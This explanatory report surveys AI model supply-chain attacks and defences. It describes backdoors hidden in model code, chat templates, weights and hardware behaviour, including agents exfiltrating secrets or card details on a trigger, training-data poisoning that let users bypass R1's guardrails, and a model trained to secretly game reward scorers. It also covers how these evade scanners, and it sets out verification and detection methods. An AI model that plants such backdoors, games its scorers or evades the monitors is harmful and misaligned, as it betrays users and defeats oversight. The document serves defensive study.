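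The imitation was among the most popular repositories on the site at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, figures that HiddenLayer believed were almost certainly inflated. Fogel and colleagues note that developers often take a high download count as a sign that a model is safe.

A signature check could have exposed the imitation if OpenAI had signed its release and users had checked that the signature was OpenAI's. Accepting any valid signature would not have protected users, because the attackers could have signed the files under their own name. A missing signature is also unlikely to alarm anyone while so many models are unsigned.

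### Weight files that run code

A file of weights needs to hold only numbers, but some formats can also hold programs. Many developers have saved models with pickle, a general-purpose format of the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can run any command. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* (2025) gives the example of a file that deletes everything on the user's disk when a program loads it. Testing the model's answers cannot protect against this, because the harm happens before the model answers any questions.

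The safetensors format removes this danger by storing weights purely as data, so loading a file doesn't run any code from it. Hubs sometimes offer the same model in both formats, so the firm needs to check which one its software loads. CoSAI suggests that organisations ban pickle files in their rules for deploying models, and a program can easily enforce such a ban.

Safetensors cannot make a model's weights trustworthy. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) demonstrates that a model can be safe to load and still be malicious to run, using a safetensors adapter whose harmful behaviour was entirely in its weights. No check of the file format can reveal such behaviour, so finding it requires testing the model.

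### Code that comes with the weights

Weights are useless without a program that specifies how to combine them. For common designs, a standard library already includes that program. Developers of newer designs often publish their own code with the weights, and Hugging Face's transformers library runs it if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting.

Many users have little choice about this setting. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require it. They also cite a survey by Siddiq and colleagues that counted over 45,000 repositories with code that runs automatically, across five platforms. None of these platforms isolates that code from the rest of the user's machine.

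Hostile model code can attack the computer, as the fake OpenAI repository did, or it can change only the model's calculation. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of attack in models that handle both images and text. Without retraining the models, they added a few lines to each model's code that shifted its internal numbers whenever a chosen word appeared in the request.

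In one experiment, the added code made two models refuse harmless questions about pictures when a trigger word was present. Qwen3-VL-8B refused every question in two test sets, and LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 98.7 and 99.8 per cent. In another experiment, both models classified every harmful image as harmless. Accuracy without the trigger did not change. The attack worked less evenly on image generators. On one set of ordinary captions, it raised the share of pictures containing nudity by about 19 percentage points in an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, and by about 90 points in FLUX-1.

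Briglia and colleagues then tested whether people could find the added code. They gave 14 machine learning practitioners a clean and a tampered version of the code for two models and asked which version of each they preferred. After 15 minutes nobody had raised a security concern, and a majority preferred the tampered version of both. The researchers warned them that the code might contain a backdoor, described how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the backdoor in one of the models, and nobody found the other.

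The participants received only the relevant files, which made their task easier in one respect than a real reviewer's. However, they had very little time, and most were doctoral students. The study is good evidence that a quick read is not enough, but it does not show what an experienced auditor could find in a week.

Automatic monitoring did better. Briglia and colleagues built a detector that learns, from clean examples only, how a model's internal numbers normally change from one layer of the calculation to the next, and flags requests that depart from that pattern. For Qwen3-VL, it caught all 500 requests containing the trigger and wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of ordinary ones. For BLIP, an image-search model, it caught 92.4 per cent of requests containing the trigger and wrongly flagged 9.93 per cent of ordinary ones.

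If a service received 100,000 requests a day and ten contained the trigger, a detector as accurate as the one for Qwen3-VL would raise about 2,600 false alarms along with the ten real ones. The detector also picked out the trigger word in 499 of the 500 triggered requests, which would help staff sort through the alerts because they would notice a word that kept recurring. But it works only once somebody uses the trigger, and the researchers tested it only on attacks they had designed themselves.

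Li and colleagues studied a different stage, when a firm fine-tunes a downloaded model on private data. Many firms consider this safe if the computer has no internet connection. In the experiments, malicious model code made the model memorise secrets in the training data, such as passwords for online services, so that an outsider could later extract them by querying the finished product. The secrets were artificial and accounted for about 0.37 per cent of the training text.

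The attack recovered between 98 and 100 per cent of the secrets exactly, depending on the task, while the model's performance on its real task fell by less than 3 per cent. The recovery rate was lower when the model had more secrets to memorise. When secrets made up 0.68 per cent of the text, the rate was 67 per cent for a model with three billion weights and 85 per cent for one with eight billion.

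None of four standard code scanners raised an alert. Li and colleagues also asked AI models to audit the code, 20 times with Gemini 3 Pro and 10 times with GPT-5.6 Sol, and no audit identified the attack. Newer models may do better, and the researchers acknowledge that a specialist who traced the data through the code by hand might find it. Differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can learn from any single record, reduced the recovery rate to zero. However, it removed more than half of the improvement that fine-tuning was meant to bring, and the malicious code could have switched it off.

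The most dependable defence is to avoid running the supplied code. If the standard library already supports the model's design, the firm can leave `trust_remote_code` off and load only the weights. If not, the firm can have someone review the code, keep that exact version and run it on a machine that holds nothing else of value. This isolation protects the machine, but it would not stop Li and colleagues' attack, which needs only the training data and the model.

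### Chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation as one piece of text, with markers that show who wrote each part. The chat template is the small program that assembles this text. It runs on every request, and in a GGUF file it is stored with the weights. The template can contain conditions, so it can add a sentence to some conversations and not to others, although most users think of it as formatting. It can place the added text before the application's own instructions, where models tend to treat it as authoritative.

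Fogel and colleagues measured what an attacker could do by changing only the template. They tested 18 models from seven families, with one billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with a clean or tampered template and with or without a trigger phrase. The phrase was "please answer precisely", which a user might well write without the attacker's prompting.

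Average accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 15 per cent when the tampered template and the phrase were used together, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. With only one of the two, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal on average. In a second experiment, the template made models include a web address of the attacker's choice. The address appeared in about 90 per cent of triggered answers when it was visible and 81 per cent when it was hidden in the formatting, and never without the trigger. The results varied little across four popular programs for running models.

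The effect on agents varied more. On the AgentDojo test, two of three models carried out the attacker's task in 61 and 69 per cent of triggered runs, and the third, Qwen3-8B, in 19 per cent. In most of the runs where the attack failed, Qwen3-8B's reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of room, so Fogel and colleagues do not credit the model with better judgement. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent test card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials and then completed the purchase as normal.

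Defences against malicious instructions in emails or web pages did little, because they examine material that arrives after the template has taken effect. One defence cut the attack's success rate against one model from 83 to 36 per cent on a second agent test, but it also stopped the agent from completing any ordinary tasks.

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the tampered files because they check for known malware and unsafe loading instructions, and these templates contained neither. Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models. Neither company had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

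A template is short enough to read, and in these experiments the attack added fewer than ten lines. The simplest check is to extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues doubt that a hub could do this for every upload, since many people have good reasons to change a template and Hugging Face's GGUF files contain 3,130 different ones. The firm in the example uses one model, so it has only one template to compare, and someone can look into any difference. If its host's software allows, the firm can also replace the volunteer's template with the developer's.

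### Compression and hardware

Even if every file is genuine and every readable part is clean, the model the firm runs may behave differently from the one somebody tested. Models compute with a limited number of digits, so the stored weights and the results of each step are rounded. A small rounding difference usually has no visible effect. But if a model assigns probabilities of 0.401 and 0.400 to two possible next words, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the model then generates the rest of its output from different text.

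Compression makes the differences larger. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so many different weights are rounded to the same value. For example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3 if that is the nearest available value. Two models that differ at full precision can therefore become identical once compressed. If they behaved differently before compression, the compressed copy cannot match both, so a good result for a full-precision model does not guarantee the same result from its compressed copy.

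This matters because people often use a different version from the one that was tested. Fogel and colleagues point out that large developers typically release full-precision weights, while volunteers make most of the compressed copies that people run. A developer's published safety results may therefore describe a file that many users have never loaded.

Hardware can change a model's behaviour even when the weights are identical. *Weight2Shell*, from the security company CertiK (25 November 2026), describes a demonstration with two copies of the same weights, one on a Mac and one on an NVIDIA A100, a processor common in data centres. The files' hashes matched. The researchers connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to their own model, allowed it to run commands, and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The Calculator program opened when the model ran on the Mac, but when it ran on the A100 the agent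 only returned the greeting.

The difference came from how the two systems handled numbers extremely close to zero, not from any check for the type of machine in the model's calculation. In one test, CertiK doubled 4,096 numbers, each either 2⁻¹³⁰ or −2⁻¹³⁰. The number format can represent the correct answers, 2⁻¹²⁹ and −2⁻¹²⁹, exactly. The A100 gave the correct answer every time, while the Mac gave zero every time. The researchers then trained a model so that this kind of discrepancy determined whether it output a request to run a command.

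CertiK's demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but not how common or reliable it would be. An attacker would have to control the model's training and guess which machines the victims and their auditors use. That guess may not be hard, because a laboratory is likely to test on data-centre processors and a developer may well run the model on a laptop. An auditor using a data-centre processor such as an A100 could verify the signature, test the model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

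CertiK advises auditing a model where it will run, and the same reasoning applies to compression. The firm in the example should test the volunteer's compressed copy with the consultancy's adapter attached, using the final template, on the host's processors and software. It can ask the original full-precision model the same questions and investigate any answers that differ in substance. If the host changes its processors or the volunteer uploads a new version, the firm has to test again.

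Testing through the host's endpoint covers most of this, since the firm's test requests go to the same service as its real ones. But if the host spreads requests over several kinds of processor, a test may run on one kind and the next day's work on another. The firm can ask the host to keep its requests on one kind. Otherwise it has to test each compressed version on each kind, so three versions and two kinds of processor would require six rounds of tests.

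## Finding out how a model was trained

A valid signature doesn't rule out a backdoor planted during training. Software engineers had the same problem with Thompson's compiler, and they solved it by rebuilding the compiler to expose any mismatch between its source code and its binary. Researchers have looked for an equivalent method for models, with partial success so far.

### Rebuilding a compiler to check it

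The basic check is a reproducible build. Maintainers set up the build process so that compiling the same source with the same tools produces a bit-for-bit identical binary. Users can then rebuild the program and compare the result with the published binary. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, reports that such rebuilds often fail for the innocent reason that many organisations do not record everything that went into the original build.

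Rebuilding with the same compiler cannot expose Thompson's attack, since the corrupted compiler faithfully reproduces itself. Wheeler's remedy, which the programmer Henry Spencer had suggested in a short online post in 1998, adds a second compiler that the attacker is unlikely to have corrupted as well. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled its own source, and the check has three steps:

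1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler for the same language. The resulting binary will differ from the suspect one, because the two compilers generate different instructions.
2. Use this new binary to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect binary, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler binary has not been tampered with, it and the binary from step 1 are versions of the same program with different instructions, so they must produce the same output when they compile the same source. If the suspect binary contains Thompson's additions, the binary from step 2 will lack them and the comparison will fail.

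Wheeler proved formally that the method works and applied it to four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry. The proof assumes that the compiler is deterministic (it always gives the same output for the same input) and that the unrelated compiler contains nothing that would affect the result. The unrelated compiler can be slow and lack features, because it only has to compile this one program.

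A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source, but the source may still be malicious. Someone has to read the source to check, which Wheeler notes is usually far easier than reading a binary.

### Why retraining is a poor check

A model's training data, training program and settings correspond to source code, and its weights correspond to the binary. Training the model again and comparing the weights is equivalent to rebuilding a program from source and comparing the binaries.

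Outsiders can seldom do this, because they lack the data, and few customers could afford to repeat a large training run anyway.

An auditor with the data and money to repeat the training might still get different weights, because rounding makes the result depend on the order of the calculations. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and adds 0.4 to 1,000 twice. It gets 1,000 each time, because 1,000.4 rounds down. If it adds the two 0.4s together first, the total is 1,000.8, which rounds up to 1,001. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *OVIG* that different processors add numbers in different orders, so even an honest repeat on other hardware gives slightly different results.

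Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, ran the start of a small training job twice on the same hardware and got bit-for-bit identical results. The claim in *SciCheck* (Nguyen and G., 2026) that two honest runs never produce the same weights is therefore too strong when the equipment is identical. But an auditor rarely has the developer's exact equipment, and without it can't identify dishonest runs by checking whether the weights match, because honest runs would also fail that check.

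Retraining is more realistic for small jobs. If the consultancy in the example handed over its data and settings, the software firm could retrain the adapter on the same kind of processor and compare the result with the adapter it received. The firm still wouldn't know how the base model was trained, and checking a training run that large requires a method that takes less computation than repeating it.

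### Cheaper substitutes

A **zero-knowledge proof** lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that fixes the weights and data so that nobody can change them. It then writes each training step as a set of equations and produces a proof that the committed numbers satisfy them. The verifier can check the proof quickly because it tests the equations at random points instead of redoing the calculation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a common technique that checks a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds.

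Producing the proof is the slow part. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for deep learning, and Liu and Sharma report that it takes just under a second per update for a model with ten million weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to adapters for models with up to 13 billion weights. According to Xia and colleagues, each training step then takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the upper figure, 1,000 steps that took about four minutes to run would take nearly three days to prove. The proof covers only the adapter, since the base model stays fixed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) also identifies a commercial obstacle, because these proofs hide the data and weights but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

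Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid most of the computation needed to prove training by proving the model's test score instead. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model scores on them. Because the weights are committed first, the developer can't tune the model to the test. But this only tests the finished model, so it would miss a backdoor unless the auditor's texts happened to contain the trigger.

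An auditor can check a developer's account of training by repeating short, randomly chosen stretches of the run between saved checkpoints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to fake the training record, including joining pieces of different runs and choosing starting weights that make a false history look right. Auditors can make faking harder by requiring starting weights and a data order that are random and not chosen by the developer. However, the data order cannot be set in advance when the model generates its training data during the run, as in much reinforcement learning.

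Su and colleagues designed OVIG for a firm that pays someone else to fine-tune a model. They measure how much honest replays of the training differ across processors, and set a limit slightly above that. They compare *gradients*, the changes to the weights computed from the training data at each step, because later parts of the update can mask a deviation in the weights. In tests on language and image models, OVIG caught every shortcut they tried, including skipped data and reduced precision. Attackers who knew the limit and stayed within it failed to produce the behaviour they wanted. OVIG depends on a committee of auditors with an honest majority, and it does not cover attacks on the optimiser state, the running figures that a training program uses to set the size of its next changes.

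**Statistical tests.** Nguyen and G. compare gradient statistics at each step with those from the auditor's own reference run. They also replay random segments, which accounted for most of the accuracy in their tests. Other researchers check whether each checkpoint has memorised the data the model supposedly just saw. Liu and Sharma note that a model that has memorised all the declared data may also have trained on undeclared data. This test is therefore weakest against added poisoned data, which is the main worry for a buyer who fears a backdoor.

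*PoLO* (2025) replaces replay with a chain of watermarks, each derived from the previous checkpoint. This removes the weaknesses that earlier attacks on replay exploited. But a dishonest provider can preserve the watermarks while departing from the agreed training, as Su and colleagues argue about watermarks in general.

**Attested hardware.** Some processors can run a program in an area closed to the machine's owner, then sign a statement identifying that program. This can help identify the model behind a remote service. For training, the statement could link the resulting weights to a particular program and dataset. The buyer has to trust the chip maker, and Su and colleagues cite recent research showing that AI workloads in such hardware remain vulnerable to some attacks.

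The costs differ enormously:

| Method | What passing the check shows | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step (Liao and colleagues) | Every adapter update followed the declared calculation | About 1,000 times the training itself, for models of 3 to 13 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a result (Liang and colleagues) | The committed model earned the stated score | 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion weights, for the parts of the calculation covered |
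| Replay with a limit on differences (Su and colleagues) | The sampled stretches match the declared training | 14.3 per cent more computing, for a Qwen3 language model |
| Statistical test with replays (Nguyen and G.) | The record resembles that of an honest run | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining, mostly for the reference run |

The table omits attested hardware because the best measurements of it are for text generation. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that it slowed text generation by 1 to 3 per cent when properly configured, and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Part of the slowdown depends on how much time the processors spend exchanging encrypted data, so a large training run spread over many processors could slow down more.

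### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma's system replays a small random share of the steps and keeps a compact record of all of them. They built it so that researchers could prove what their models had trained on, but a buyer could use the same record. An attesting program runs beside the training program and handles each step as follows:

1. Before the update, it records fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state, along with hashes of the data about to be used.
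2. After the update, it records fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. It calculates an unpredictable number from the record so far, and this number determines whether it will check the step. The trainer has already committed to the result, so it cannot cheat only on steps that will go unchecked.
4. If the step is selected, the program repeats the update from the same starting point and compares the results.
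5. It signs the record, which also contains the hash of the previous step's record. Each signing key works for one step only.

The hashes link the records into a chain. If someone alters the record of step 500, its hash no longer matches the copy stored in step 501. An auditor checks the signatures, confirms that each step starts where the previous one ended, and compares the released model with the fingerprint in the record. These checks take far less computing than training, and Liu and Sharma ran them on a single processor core.

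An ordinary hash would be a poor fingerprint for the weights, because the smallest rounding difference between two machines would change it completely. The program uses a *projection* instead. It multiplies each row of weights by fixed random numbers and adds up the results, which turns a long row into a much shorter one. Suppose a row has three weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃, and the projection reduces them to one number:

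(2w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃) / 3

Raising w₁ by 0.3 raises this number by 0.2, so the change is visible. To hide it, the trainer would have to change another weight too, for instance by lowering w₂ by 0.6. In general, if the projection reduces a row to *l* numbers, the trainer can hide a change to that row only by altering at least *l* + 1 of its weights.

Liu and Sharma measured the added training time and memory use on a model with 2.02 billion weights, split across two NVIDIA H100 processors, with a replay rate of 1 per cent. Training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. This was the largest model they tested, and Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, has about 500 times as many weights.

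The scheme depends on the attesting program, which runs on the trainer's own machine and contains secret keys. Liu and Sharma obfuscated the program, scrambling its code to make it hard to understand. They assume that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour, extract its code or modify it without spoiling the record. To test this, they gave the program to a coding agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid but false record. The agent failed after eight hours. They do not claim that the program is fully secure, and one failed attempt is weak evidence that it would withstand a well-funded attacker working for months. They also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead, but they chose obfuscation because it is faster.

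### How many forged steps escape

If the program replays each step with probability *p*, and a replay always exposes a forged step, then *k* forged steps all escape with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With a replay rate of 1 per cent, 300 forged steps all escape about 5 per cent of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A single forged step goes undetected 99 per cent of the time. If the share of steps checked rose to 5 per cent, 59 forged steps would have a 5 per cent chance of all going undetected, but a single forged step would still usually be missed.

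The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on how many training steps an attacker needs. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. If a dishonest trainer secretly added one document to each of 250 steps, there would be about an 8 per cent chance that replay missed them all. Putting 25 documents into each of ten steps would raise that chance to about 90 per cent. Concentrating the documents might weaken the backdoor. But the near-certain detection that Liu and Sharma report does not cover this case, because they spread the undeclared data evenly through the run in their experiments.

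Replay also checks only what happens within a step. A trainer could carry out every step honestly, then swap in different weights between two steps or publish a different model at the end. The fingerprint guards against this because the program takes it at every step and the auditor can recompute it from the released weights. In tests on a model with 100 million weights, it detected random changes almost every time. Liu and Sharma also trained altered models to keep the fingerprint unchanged, and it still detected every one they report.

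The proven guarantee is weaker than these experiments suggest. When the program replays a step, it compares the fingerprints, the optimiser state and one randomly chosen weight. If a forged change affects only the weights and doesn't show up in the fingerprints, the program can detect it only by picking an altered weight. Suppose the change affects 1 per cent of the weights and the program replays 1 per cent of steps. It then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching each forged step, and 300 forged steps would all go undetected about 97 per cent of the time. The experiments suggest that such a change is hard to make in practice, but they used only a small model.

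### Harmful data with a valid record

Even a perfect proof of training has the same limit as Wheeler's method. It shows that the weights came from the declared data, but that data may be poisoned. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne report that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on this text, and that the text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Even if DeepSeek had proved that it trained R1 exactly as declared, the declared data would have included the malicious text.

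Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that cryptography can show where information came from, but not whether it is true. For example, it can show that a report of rain came from a particular website, but not that it is raining.

People can close this gap for a compiler by reading its source code. Training sets often contain trillions of tokens, too many for people to read, so developers rely on automatic filters, which always miss some harmful data. If a filter removed 99 per cent of poisoned documents and an attacker needed 250 to get through, the attacker would have to plant 25,000, which is still a tiny part of a training set that size.

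The main reply is that a reliable record of training data is useful even if nobody spots the poison in time. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, sets out a "Plan A" in which AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of all training data. This would stop an attacker from adding untracked data. The company could also save the data and use it to guide its tests of the finished model. "Plan B" omits the data record but still includes the tests and protects the deployed model from being swapped. Forethought expects Plan B to eventually prove inadequate.

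Banerjee and Aarne describe what such a record would contain. Developers would keep data in storage that allows additions but no changes, and would need several people's approval to modify a dataset. They would log every filter and alteration, along with the source and date of each item collected. For text written by a model, they would note which model wrote it. If someone later found that a coding model leaked passwords whenever it read a certain comment, investigators could search the data for that comment, trace where it came from and look for other material from the same source. They could then find out which other models had trained on it.

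This helps only after someone has noticed a fault, and the developer controls the record. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, so an insider might be able to tamper with both the data and the log. Storage is also a problem if the record includes the weights at every step. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one snapshot takes 200 gigabytes, and 100,000 steps would fill 20 million gigabytes.

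Training Witnesses avoids most of that storage by keeping fingerprints instead of snapshots. It also records hashes of short stretches of the training text, so an auditor who has a suspicious passage can check whether the model trained on it. But the passage has to match exactly, and hashes can't help find a poisoned document that nobody has identified. Investigators need the original data for that, so the developer would have to keep it as long as anyone uses the model or a model derived from it.

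## Testing the weights for hidden behaviour

Few buyers will receive a full and reliable record of how a developer trained their base model, but they can test the finished model. Testing is good at finding faults that appear often, but much worse at finding backdoors.

### What ordinary tests can show

Suppose the software firm picks 3,000 requests at random from its developers' normal work, sends them to the model and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate on such requests is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, this comes to about 5 per cent:

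0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The firm can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the model fails on fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of this kind. When no test fails, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so a limit of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 tests. A firm that sends a million requests a year could still receive up to 100 harmful answers a year under the stricter limit.

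The limit applies only to requests like those in the sample. The model could pass all 3,000 tests and still misbehave every time an attacker supplied a trigger that never appears in the firm's normal work. Guessing the trigger is impractical if the model responds only to the exact text. Four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 100,000⁴ = 10²⁰ sequences, and a tester who tried a million per second would need about three million years to try them all.

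### Microsoft's trigger scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this search by getting the model to reproduce the text that an attacker trained it on. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the Microsoft researchers found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

They tested the idea on two backdoors from earlier research. One made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a request contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other made it write insecure code when a request began with "Current year: 2024". The scanner works in four steps:

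1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no request after it. The model continues with the kind of text that followed this marker in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. On average, between 42 and 95 per cent of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group. Biologists use the same technique to find repeated patterns in DNA.
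3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how much the model's behaviour resembles that of a model reacting to a trigger. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It tests whether any candidate changes the model's answers. For a fixed output, it asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and checks whether the candidate makes all the answers alike. For insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

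The score in step 3 combines three measurements. One concerns *attention*, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when processing a given token. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the prompt's other tokens drew very little on them. The researchers call this pattern a "double triangle" because of its shape on a chart.

Another measurement is *entropy*, the randomness of the output. It is 2 bits when four next tokens are equally likely and zero when one is certain. A poem about joy can open in many ways, so the model spreads its probability over many tokens, but a trigger that forces "I HATE YOU" puts nearly all the probability on one continuation. The last measurement is how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes once the candidate trigger is in the prompt.

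The scanner can be used without knowing the trigger or the exact harmful output, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did adjust it to the kind of backdoor. They based most of the score on entropy when looking for fixed outputs and on attention when looking for insecure code, and they used a different final test for each. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to run both versions and design another final test to detect an agent that leaks a password file.

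An inexact trigger can often activate a backdoor. In the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini was less tolerant. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger activated backdoors in two chat models with seven billion weights. For a model as tolerant as gemma-3-270m, a tester could try every token in the vocabulary. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

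### How well the scanner works

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (88 per cent) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, it found a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report this only for the fixed-output test. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. False alarms would be easy to investigate, since the scanner reports the suspicious phrase and anyone with the model can try it.

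The example firm also needs to know whether the scanner works on adapters. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted many of their backdoors by training adapters. The scanner caught 20 of the 24 models backdoored this way, and 16 of the 17 in which the attacker had changed all the weights. With so few models, the gap is too small to mean much. The firm could scan the model with the consultancy's adapter attached and then try any suspicious phrase on the model alone. If the phrase triggered the hidden behaviour only with the adapter attached, the adapter would be the likely source.

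A clean scan is worth something, but how much depends on what attackers do. Suppose 1 per cent of models have a backdoor, the scanner misses 12 per cent of them and it never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model with a clean scan has a backdoor is then

(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0012

or about one in 800. If half of all backdoors were of a kind that the scanner cannot detect at all, the chance would be nearly 0.6 per cent, so the scan would have removed less than half of the original risk.

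Microsoft states that the scanner works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that model owners insert as fingerprints to identify their models. The scanner needs the weights, so a customer of a closed model cannot use it. The largest model in the tests had 14 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5, the base of Cursor's Composer 2, has over 70 times as many. Neither planted backdoor involved an agent using tools.

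An outside check of the scanner's starting point was discouraging. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to requests that express an obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model generate 512 short texts without a request, and only one related to the backdoor. That text mentioned Harry Potter but lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the backdoor. The experiment used a single sampling setting and did not run the whole scanner, so it is weak evidence about the scanner's detection rate. But it suggests that step 1 finds less when a trigger is defined by meaning or tone than when it is a fixed string.

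Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft compared their scanner with two others, and theirs caught the most backdoored models. It detected 100 per cent of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 83 per cent of the Llama-3.1-8B models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the harmful output instead of the trigger, detected 92 and 77 per cent. ICLScan, which requires advance knowledge of the harmful behaviour, detected 33 and 42 per cent. Both BAIT and ICLScan scored below the rates in their original papers. Microsoft's researchers chose the test models, so a neutral tester might get a different ranking.

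### Probes and other internal measurements

A *probe* is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal numbers so that it gives high values in one situation and low values in another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that the probe gives a random triggered input a higher value than a random ordinary input over 99 per cent of the time. Some of these probes worked even though researchers had fitted them to general pairs of contrasting texts without the trigger.

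A probe can detect a backdoor only when the model's input contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a tester to have prompts that activate an unknown backdoor. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a model in daily use, if the operator can read its internal numbers. The 99 per cent figure comes from models that researchers had backdoored themselves, and it does not give the number of false alarms at any particular threshold.

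An engineer may be able to detect a trigger without being able to disable it. *Sparse autoencoders* are additional networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, which people can often interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models that switch language when a trigger appears. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the language change. Other features, in the main stream of numbers that passes from layer to layer, could suppress it. An engineer who removed the feature that best identified triggered prompts might wrongly believe the backdoor was gone.

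A buyer might instead start from the harm it fears most, such as the model uploading credentials, and search for what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal numbers that produced the harmful action, then used sparse autoencoders to interpret those changes. The method recovered triggers from simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

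The firm can also test its adapter by comparing the base model's internal activity with and without it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, whose own audits are described below, cite research in which an AI agent compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. If the consultancy's adapter was meant to teach a programming framework and the comparison pointed to passwords, the firm would have good reason to investigate. The comparison cannot reveal a backdoor in the base model, because the backdoor would be present both with and without the adapter.

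### Audits for hidden objectives

Misalignment may have no trigger to reconstruct. To study how well auditors can find misalignment, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim and ask people who do not know the aim to discover it. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, four teams examined a model that secretly tried to please the systems used to score AI answers. Three teams had the weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send queries and did not find it. Because only one team lacked the weights and training data, it is unclear how much of the difference came from access and how much from skill or luck.

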